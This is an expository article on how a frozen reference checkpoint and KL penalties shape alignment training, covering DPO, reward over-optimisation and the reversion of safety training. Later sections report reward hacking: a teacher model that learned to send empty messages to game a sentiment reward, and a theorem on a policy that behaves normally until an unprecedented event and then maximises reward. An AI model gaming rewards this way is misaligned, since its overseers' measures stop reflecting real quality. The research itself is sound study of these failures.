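# Pulling a model toward or pushing it away from a reference checkpoint during alignment training

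## What a reference checkpoint is and how distance from it is measured

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one moment in training. Developers who train an existing model further often keep one checkpoint frozen, called the reference checkpoint or reference model, and compare the changing model with it. Some training objectives include a pull term, which penalises distance from the reference checkpoint, mostly to protect abilities the model already has. Others include a push term, which rewards that distance, mostly to remove something from the model, such as hazardous knowledge.

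Distance from a reference checkpoint is relevant to AI safety because developers add most safety behaviour, such as refusals, to a model that already exists. The pre-intervention checkpoint is the model just before such a change. Later training may undo the change, plausibly more easily if the model never moved far from that checkpoint. Testing this requires defining "far" and choosing which checkpoint to measure from.

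### The stages of training

A large language model is trained in stages, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge but does not consistently answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to do so by training it on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, used about 10,000 examples for SFT and a little over 30,000 prompts each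 for training the reward model and for reinforcement learning.

Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, uses about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. For several 2026 models, developers went further, training a set of specialised copies and then one final model to imitate them all. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work. After release, the developer or a customer may fine-tune the model again.

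Pretraining starts from random weights, so it has no reference worth keeping. For SFT, the natural reference is the base model. In RLHF, it is usually a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint, although *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the base model as an alternative. Later rounds of reinforcement learning can use an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint; *ARMOR* (2026) penalizes departure from the best model found so far instead of from the initial one. For fine-tuning after release, the obvious reference is the released model, and for unlearning (training meant to remove specified knowledge), it is the checkpoint from before the unlearning began.

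The distances between these checkpoints differ greatly. *GRRR* (2026) splits the total weight change from base model to final model into an SFT part and a reinforcement-learning part. The SFT part accounts for most of the length, and the reinforcement-learning part is nearly orthogonal to it. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in a four-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. A moderate amount of SFT moved the weights moderately, too much SFT moved a small subset of them extremely far from the base model, and the reinforcement learning that followed moved them much less. A model fresh from reinforcement learning may therefore be close to its SFT checkpoint but far from its base model, so describing a model as "close to the reference" is only informative if the reference is specified.

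### Three senses of attraction

A model can be "attracted" to a checkpoint in three senses that are easy to confuse. The simplest is a pull term in the training objective, and this kind of attraction disappears if the term is removed. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a standard form, which minimises the error on a new task plus a weighted squared distance from the weights at the end of the previous task.

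"Attraction" can also describe training that merely ended near where it began. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, and the common intuition, described in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), is that few steps leave the parameters relatively close to their starting values. Stopping early therefore resembles adding a pull term. For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to their weighted penalty under suitable conditions, including a learning rate that can differ by direction. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) notes that the older argument for this resemblance also applies when the starting point is not zero, as in fine-tuning.

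Reinforcement learning shows the same tendency in the model's outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and adding no pull term. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning lost less of the model's earlier ability than SFT did and stayed closer to the starting model's output probabilities. They attribute this to reinforcement learning training on the model's own answers, which reinforces answers that already had some probability, whereas SFT moves the model toward whatever answers are in the dataset. They prove that, with rewards of zero or one and under some regularity conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect-scoring model nearest the starting model.

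Reversion is the return, during follow-up training, of behaviour that an intervention had removed. The finding that fine-tuned models move back quickly when someone reverses the training is called rebound. Attraction to a checkpoint is a prediction about what later training will undo only when it means reversion. Suppose a developer trains a model for 200 steps to refuse questions about nerve agents, and the model ends near its pre-intervention checkpoint because the run was short. The shortness of the run and the presence of a pull term don't show whether the refusals will survive when a customer then trains the model on tax documents.

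### Distance between outputs

The most common measure compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical. Its value can change when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, which is one reason it is not strictly a mathematical distance. It is called reverse KL when the model in training comes first and the reference second, and forward KL when the order is switched. Lambert explains that most RLHF systems penalise reverse KL, partly because it is easy to estimate by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give them.

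The direction of the KL divergence matters a good deal. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, the reference gives each 50%, and training raises the first to 99%. Reverse KL is then 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If the second reply disappears, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite. The reverse KL penalty for dropping something the reference did therefore has a low upper limit, as *ARMOR* also points out. For a new behaviour, reverse KL gives the larger penalty. If the reference gives a reply a 1 in 10,000 chance and the trained model gives it a 1 in 2 chance, reverse KL is 3.9 and forward KL is only 0.69.

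Either number also depends on which prompts are used to measure it. Two models may agree almost perfectly about cooking and differ sharply about chemistry, and an average over mostly cooking questions will hide the difference.

### Distance between weights and between activations

Weight distance ignores outputs and measures the straight line between two sets of weights:

$$\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{ref},i})^2}.$$

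This treats every weight alike, though some matter far more than others. A common correction multiplies each squared change by an importance score $F_i$:

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{ref},i})^2.$$

The usual score comes from the Fisher information. It is the average squared slope of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight, so a weight scores high if, as *MixSD* (2026) describes it, disturbing the weight strongly affects the model's likelihood. The full Fisher matrix $F$, which also records how weights act together, links the two families of measure. For a small weight change $\delta$, *In-Cell Learning* (2026) derives

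$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

with an error that shrinks as the cube of the change. Near the reference, then, importance-weighted distance is roughly KL divergence. Far away it need not be.

A third option looks inside the network, at its activations: the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. If $h(q)$ is the list of activations at the last token of prompt $q$, one can average the relative change over a set of prompts $Q$:

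$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\|h(q)-h_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\|_2}{\|h_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\|_2}.$$

Linear mode connectivity asks about the ground between two models. Draw the straight line from weights $\theta_A$ to weights $\theta_B$ and compute the loss $L$ (the training error) at each point. The barrier, in the definition that *BUMP* (2026) credits to Frankle and colleagues, is

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}L\big((1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

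If the barrier is near zero, every model on the line between the two models performs well. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) observes that this usually requires the two models to share an early stretch of training, or one model's neurons to be reordered to match the other's. A fine-tuned model shares all of pretraining with its reference, so a low barrier between them would be unsurprising. In one test on language-model unlearning, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the barrier gave almost no information about relearning.

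### Close by one measure, far by another

Distance between weights can disagree badly with difference in behaviour, even in a network with two weights. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) uses the toy network $f(x)=a\cdot b\cdot x$. The weights $(a,\,b)=(1,\,1)$ and $(100,\,0.01)$ both give $f(x)=x$, although they lie about 99 units apart. The weights $(100,\,0.01)$ and $(100,\,-0.01)$ lie only 0.02 apart, but the first pair gives $f(x)=x$ and the second gives $f(x)=-x$.

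Importance weighting fixes the second comparison but not the first. At $(100,\,0.01)$ with input 1, the output changes a hundred times as fast as $b$ does, so $b$ has an importance of 10,000 if we treat the output as the mean of a bell curve with unit variance. The tiny change then counts as 4, exactly the squared difference in output. The move from $(1,\,1)$ to $(100,\,0.01)$ still looks enormous when measured from $(1,\,1)$, because importance scores apply only near the point where we compute them.

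The straight line between two points can also be misleading. The points $(100,\,0.01)$ and $(0.01,\,100)$ both give $f(x)=x$, but their midpoint gives about $2500x$. As the coordinates of each point become more unequal, with their product fixed at 1, the barrier between the points grows without limit. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for a broader class of networks.

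Real models show milder versions of this. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, one trained on ordinary worked solutions and the other on explicit statements of theorems. The theorem version's weights had moved further, by 0.602% of the base model's norm against 0.506%, but its activations had drifted less, by 28% against 87%. This is only one pair of models, but the ordering held in all 28 layers.

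Divergence averaged over outputs can also be small even when what a model can do has changed greatly. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) used a symmetric relative of KL divergence to compare a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two models hardly differed at more than 83% of token positions, but accuracy on competition mathematics rose from about 8% to about 45%. Letting the base model choose roughly one token in ten, at positions where the two disagreed, eliminated the gain.

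The most useful measure probably depends on the question. The best-studied question is how much earlier ability fine-tuning destroys, which is called forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the measures on a small image classifier. Forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for importance-weighted weight distance and a little over half for activation distances. In their language models, KL explained 71%. Other papers report a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and lost performance, and in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) the relation was often negative on one biomedical dataset, though each comparison had just six models. In *MixSD*, the direction of a weight change, meaning how much it lines up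 with the sensitive weights, predicted forgetting much better than its size did.

All of this concerns forgetting, where distance is measured from a checkpoint whose abilities one wants to keep. It doesn't yet bear on the guess about reversion, which is about distance from a checkpoint whose behaviour one wanted to remove. A measure that works for forgetting may fail for reversion.

### Pull, push and runaway push in one variable

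Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$. The new training data favour the value $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$, the reference checkpoint sits at $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and training minimises

$$\tfrac12 a(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{new}})^2+\tfrac12\lambda(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^2.$$

Here $a$ is how steeply the loss on the new data curves upward, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the second term: positive for a pull, negative for a push. Setting the slope to zero gives

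$$\theta^*=\frac{a\,\theta_{\mathrm{new}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}}{a+\lambda},$$

which is a minimum only if $a+\lambda$ is positive. With $a=1$, $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=1$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$:

| $\lambda$ | Where training settles |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67, between the reference and the new data |
| 0 | 1, where the new data alone would put it |
| −0.5 | 2, past the new data and away from the reference |
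| −0.9 | 10 |
| −1 | nowhere |

At $\lambda=-1$ the squared terms cancel and leave $\tfrac12-\theta$, which keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, so training has no minimum to reach. Just short of that point, small changes in $\lambda$ move the minimum a long way. The problem is worse in a real network because the new data barely constrain many directions in its weights. In those directions $a$ is close to zero, and even a slight push away from the reference can make the weights grow without limit. The sign can also be flipped when working with output probabilities. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) lets the coefficient on the reference model go negative, which amplifies outputs to which the reference assigns low probability.

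The same example illustrates the other two senses of attraction. Without the second term, ten gradient steps of size 0.1 starting from 0 bring $\theta$ to 0.65, almost where the pull of 0.5 left it. If follow-up training then moves $\theta$ back toward 0 with the same step size, a model at 0.67 comes within 0.1 of the reference after about 18 steps and a model at 2 after about 28, so three times the distance takes roughly 50% more steps. If the follow-up training moves $\theta$ toward 3 instead, neither model returns toward the reference.

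The sign of $\lambda$ depends on whether the reference is good, which distance from it does not measure. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, show that if compression has stripped a rare but desirable behaviour from the reference, the reverse-KL penalty on recovering it grows without limit as the reference's probability for it approaches zero. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the training signal from a preference pair fades once the model does better than a reference that ranks the pair wrongly, even if the model still prefers the worse answer. Most references, though, have both something to keep and something to leave behind. An SFT checkpoint that ranks some pairs wrongly also holds the fluency and knowledge that make the model usable, and a checkpoint that contains knowledge of hazardous chemistry also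 contains knowledge of the rest of chemistry.

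## How the KL penalty pulls a model toward its reference

In the one-variable example, a pull term left the weight between the reference and the value that best fitted the new data. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect on a model's output probabilities, and the optimal probabilities also have an exact formula.

### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the reference gives it, and $r(y)$ the reward model's score for it. Training maximises

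$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. In practice, each sampled answer loses $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ from its score, so an answer that the model now gives twice as often as the reference loses $0.69\beta$.

Without the penalty, the model with the highest expected reward would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety does not increase expected reward. In training runs, the model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

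To find the optimum with the penalty, write $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and combine the two terms:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The sum looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

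The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for an agent, with a whole sequence of states in place of a single answer.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

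Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. The match is literal if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds the answer acceptable. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often, and readers accept the first 90% of the time and the second 30%. With $\beta=1$, the optimum gives the first answer 75% of the time, which is its share of all the acceptable answers. Lowering $\beta$ amounts to counting the same evidence more times. With $\beta=0.5$, the evidence is squared, as if two independent readers had to approve, and the first answer's share rises to 90%.

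On this view, the penalty gives training a sensible target, which is a whole distribution instead of one best answer. This view also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A developer could approximate $\pi^*$ by reinforcement learning, or leave the weights alone and filter the reference's answers as it produces them. Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term ruins the model, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well.

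They concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing $\beta$. It also did not explain the observation that reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Finally, it takes the reward as given, so if the reward is wrong, the update is still a correct inference, but from bad evidence.

### Two answers, one of them harmful

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference gives the harmful one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores the safe one higher by 1. Dividing one answer's optimal probability by the other's cancels $Z$, and taking logarithms gives

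$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{harmful})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{safe})}-\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}.$$

The reference gives a harmful answer with probability 0.2, so its odds of harm are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. At $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies these odds by $e^{-2}$, which reduces them to 0.034, a probability of about 3.3%. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{-10}$ and the probability falls to about 0.001%. Over a million such prompts, the model would give roughly 33,000 harmful answers at $\beta=0.5$ and roughly 11 at $\beta=0.1$.

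In log-odds, then, training shifts the reference's fault by the reward gap over $\beta$, and the shift is the same however bad the reference was. What remains scales with what the reference had:

| Harmful answers from the reference | Left at $\beta=1$ | Left at $\beta=0.5$ | Left at $\beta=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.28% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 77% | 55% | 0.04% |

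In the bottom row, at $\beta=0.5$, the optimal model still gives the harmful answer more often than the safe one, even though the reward model scores the harmful answer lower. The same pull toward the reference helps the developer when the reference is already safe and the danger comes from the new training data.

The optimum never removes the harmful answer completely, even though doing so would raise the KL divergence to only 0.22 in the 20% case. The penalty's slope grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so removing the last trace always adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

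If the reward model gives two answers to a prompt the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly as it was in the reference, at any $\beta$. This is true even if one answer is subtly dangerous and the other is sound. All of this describes the optimum, but real training usually stops short of it, and a network that shares its weights across prompts can't adjust its answers to each prompt separately.

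### The same reference without an explicit penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Any model thus corresponds to some reward for which it would be the optimum. The method then borrows the usual assumption about human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The unknown $Z$ is the same for both answers and drops out of the difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

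$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The DPO loss has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

In the two-answer example, a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the safe answer 73% of the time. With that split, the DPO loss at $\beta=0.5$ is lowest when the model gives the harmful answer 3.3% of the time, the same as before. If every rater chooses the safe answer, though, the loss keeps falling as the model moves further from the reference, and no value of $\beta$ gives it a minimum. DPO's implicit pull toward the reference therefore depends on disagreement in the labels. With one label per pair, a flexible enough model can fit every pair as if raters were unanimous, in which case it keeps moving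 away from the reference until training ends.

The model also inherits the reference's errors. Suppose the reference favours the worse of two answers by 3 in log-odds, about 20 to 1, and the reward gap in favour of the better answer, divided by $\beta$, is 2. The optimum still favours the worse answer by 1, or about 2.7 to 1. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* describes how the training signal fades in this case. In its example, which uses the same log-odds, the weight on the pair has already dropped to 12% of its maximum. Such pairs are common. The paper tested three versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as references, and even the one that had already been through preference training misranked about 45% of the pairs in a standard dataset. The paper proposes ignoring the reference on those pairs alone, which is one of several ways to weaken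 the reference's pull.

### Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward

Although the pull preserves part of every fault in the reference, developers usually keep it because the reward model is only a proxy, trained on a limited number of comparisons between a limited range of answers. As training raises the score, the model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and eventually the model finds bad answers that score well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

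Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of overoptimization, using GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

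They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ leaves the model unchanged, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distribution of the chosen answers has a KL divergence from the original model of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

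Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. If the curves hold that far, best-of-$n$ loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about seven times. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula with data up to 1,000 samples and then tested it successfully at 60,000.

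Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, below which the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to two mechanisms. Random noise in the proxy makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one, but under simple assumptions about the noise, it could not by itself make the gold score fall. They blame the fall mainly on answers outside the proxy's training range. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

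Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, runs with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without it, but the same gold scores. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, just as stopping the run earlier would have done, and they set it to zero in all their other experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold. Gao and colleagues' finding comes from a single setup, which they thought might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the model from a recent version of itself. Still, the finding suggests that over-optimisation depends mainly on how far the model moves from the reference, and much less on whether a penalty or a short run keeps it close.

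### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar algorithms over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The paper that introduced DPO had left open whether a slight drop in performance in one of its experiments was over-optimisation. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, and about as well as a quadratic in its square root. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

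How far a model can safely go also depends on how much preference data stands behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a selection problem: choose one answer from many whose true quality follows a bell curve, given $M$ noisy comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. They prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

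$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Keeping a model within $K$ nats of its reference is roughly like choosing the best of $e^K$ answers, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the mean. This accounts for the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues could not explain. The comparison data impose a similar limit, because they can identify good answers only among those that someone has compared.

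To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from 100,000 comparisons to a million justifies a budget only about 20% larger and a gain about 10% higher.

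### When extreme errors are cheap

A small KL divergence limits the damage only if producing bad answers with high scores requires a large one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can require almost none when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

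Suppose the reference gives some absurd answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at one million. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward and less than 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence. The other 99,999 in every 100,000 answers stay as they were, so users don't benefit from the higher average. When the reward has a heavy tail, there is always a more extreme answer that adds more reward per nat, and the average reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. In the formula for $\pi^*$, $Z$ is then infinite for every $\beta$, and no optimum exists.

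The first reply comes from Kwa and colleagues' own measurements. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense with a method designed for attacking models. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't exclude a heavy tail. A developer can rule one out by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues agree that this works but note that it distorts tasks in which the true stakes are heavy-tailed, such as trading shares.

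Under their result for light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that the error is independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that the reward model overrates also make answers worse. That seems right to me for length bias, for example, where padding earns a higher score and wastes the reader's time. It also means that light tails alone do not make a reward safe to optimise.

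### Harmful behaviour within a small KL budget

The reference model in RLHF is an imitator, trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because it has seen only finitely many examples. A model that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

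Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and more to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then switch to maximising the reward. No past data contradict this, so the imitator must keep giving it some weight. A model in training can therefore wait for the event and then act on that hypothesis, with a KL penalty that depends on how simple the event and the reward are. More training data barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

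Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped the KL divergence over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats. They used a cap because, with a fixed penalty, the model either found a high-scoring strategy and pursued it despite the penalty or never learned anything. Under the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment classifier scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Under the 10-nat cap, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat model's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat model's in 89%.

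Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added little. Longer conversations under the same cap on total KL divergence therefore contained at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though their KL divergence per token was lower. A developer who watches only the per-token figure could miss this.

A KL allowance of ten nats permits a large change in behavior. It equals the selection pressure of Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000, and it lets a model always produce a pattern that the reference produces only once in about 22,000 conversations. The experiment shows that a model trained on a crude reward can exploit this allowance. It did not test the theorem's more alarming claim about waiting for unprecedented events, and it led to bad conversation rather than catastrophe.

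Their remedy keeps the KL constraint but changes the reference to a more cautious imitator. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a model close to this reference is also close to the people it imitates. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, and a model tied to it might have to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations.

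### Answers the reference never gives

The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reward factor by the reference's probability, so an answer with probability zero under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. This is useful when the answer is harmful. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation distance (which adds up the absolute differences in probability) because a finite KL divergence rules out anything the reference would never do, while a limit on total variation does not.

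The KL penalty can keep a model from learning desirable answers that its reference rarely gives, as Cha and Cho argue in their study of compressed references. The penalty grows without limit as an answer's probability under the reference approaches zero, but that is only part of the problem. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of about 2 is enough to make an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference as likely as its rival. But training can reward only the answers it samples, and a run that samples a few million will probably never include this one. The penalty makes this even less likely to change by keeping the model's samples close to the reference's.

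They recommend choosing a better reference by aligning the full model first and compressing it afterwards. They tested both orders in a toy problem and in the small SmolLM2 language models. In the language models, compressing first gave substantially lower reward and less of the target behaviour. Penalising forward KL instead would soften the barrier, but they note that developers rarely use it at scale because it is less stable.

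### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward

Even a well-chosen reference does not correct the reward model's mistakes. If the reward is wrong, a larger $\beta$ only makes the model move less far in the wrong direction. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that keeping a model near its reference suppresses useful improvement and obscures the question of what training should optimise.

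They instead assume that the true reward lies within a set distance of the learned one. For each reward in that range, they consider how far the model falls short of the best model for that reward, and they train it to keep the largest shortfall small. In practice, this adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the model still rarely gives, which stops it from giving only the answer the proxy scores highest. In their tests, the gold score peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Guarding against the worst possible reward instead of the largest shortfall reached only 0.79.

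The improvement is moderate, and the gold score again came from another model. The method hedges against reward errors up to an assumed size but doesn't correct them, and Wang and colleagues still use KL drift to set that size as training proceeds. As the assumed error grows, the theoretical optimum spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers, most of which are gibberish, whereas increasing $\beta$ returns the optimum to the reference, which can write coherent text.

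## Updating, resetting or dropping the reference

With a fixed reference and a fixed $\beta$, the optimal model doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Short runs end well before the model reaches this optimum, but in a long run the model gets close enough that the penalty offsets further gains in reward, and more training changes little. Developers who want the model to keep improving can lower $\beta$, update the reference or remove it.

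### How a fixed reference becomes a brake

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports this slowdown in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that NVIDIA trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the updates shrank, even though $\beta$ was only 0.0001.

Their way of estimating the KL divergence may explain how such a small coefficient could matter. For a sampled output, the estimate is $\rho-\log\rho-1$, where $\rho$ is the reference's probability divided by the model's. If the reference gives an output 22,000 times the probability that the model does, the estimate is about 22,000, and a coefficient of 0.0001 still leaves a penalty of 2.2. By comparison, the reward signal is usually around 1, because GRPO, the algorithm they used, scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average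 for a group of answers to the same prompt.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also limit how far each update can move the model from its most recent version. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the model must then stay close to both its initial version and its most recent one. These are identical at the start, but as they separate, the region close to both shrinks and may exclude better models that a stable series of updates could reach.

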